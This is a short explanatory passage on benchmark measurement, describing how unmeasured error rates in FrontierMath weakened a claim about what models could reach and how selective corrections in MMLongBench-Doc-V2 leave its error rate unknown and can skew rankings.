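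Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* assumed that 10% of the problems had errors, a conservative figure because Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. It concluded that another 20% were likely out of reach for the models of the time. A later audit found errors in 42% of the problems, so errors rather than difficulty could account for that entire 20%.

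Reviewing only suspicious items doesn't provide the error rate that a threshold or ceiling claim needs. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a revised set of questions about documents, drew its corrections from items that one system answered confidently but got no credit for, so the paper says the overall error rate remains unmeasured. Corrections chosen this way can also distort a ranking, because they can raise that system's score but never lower it.
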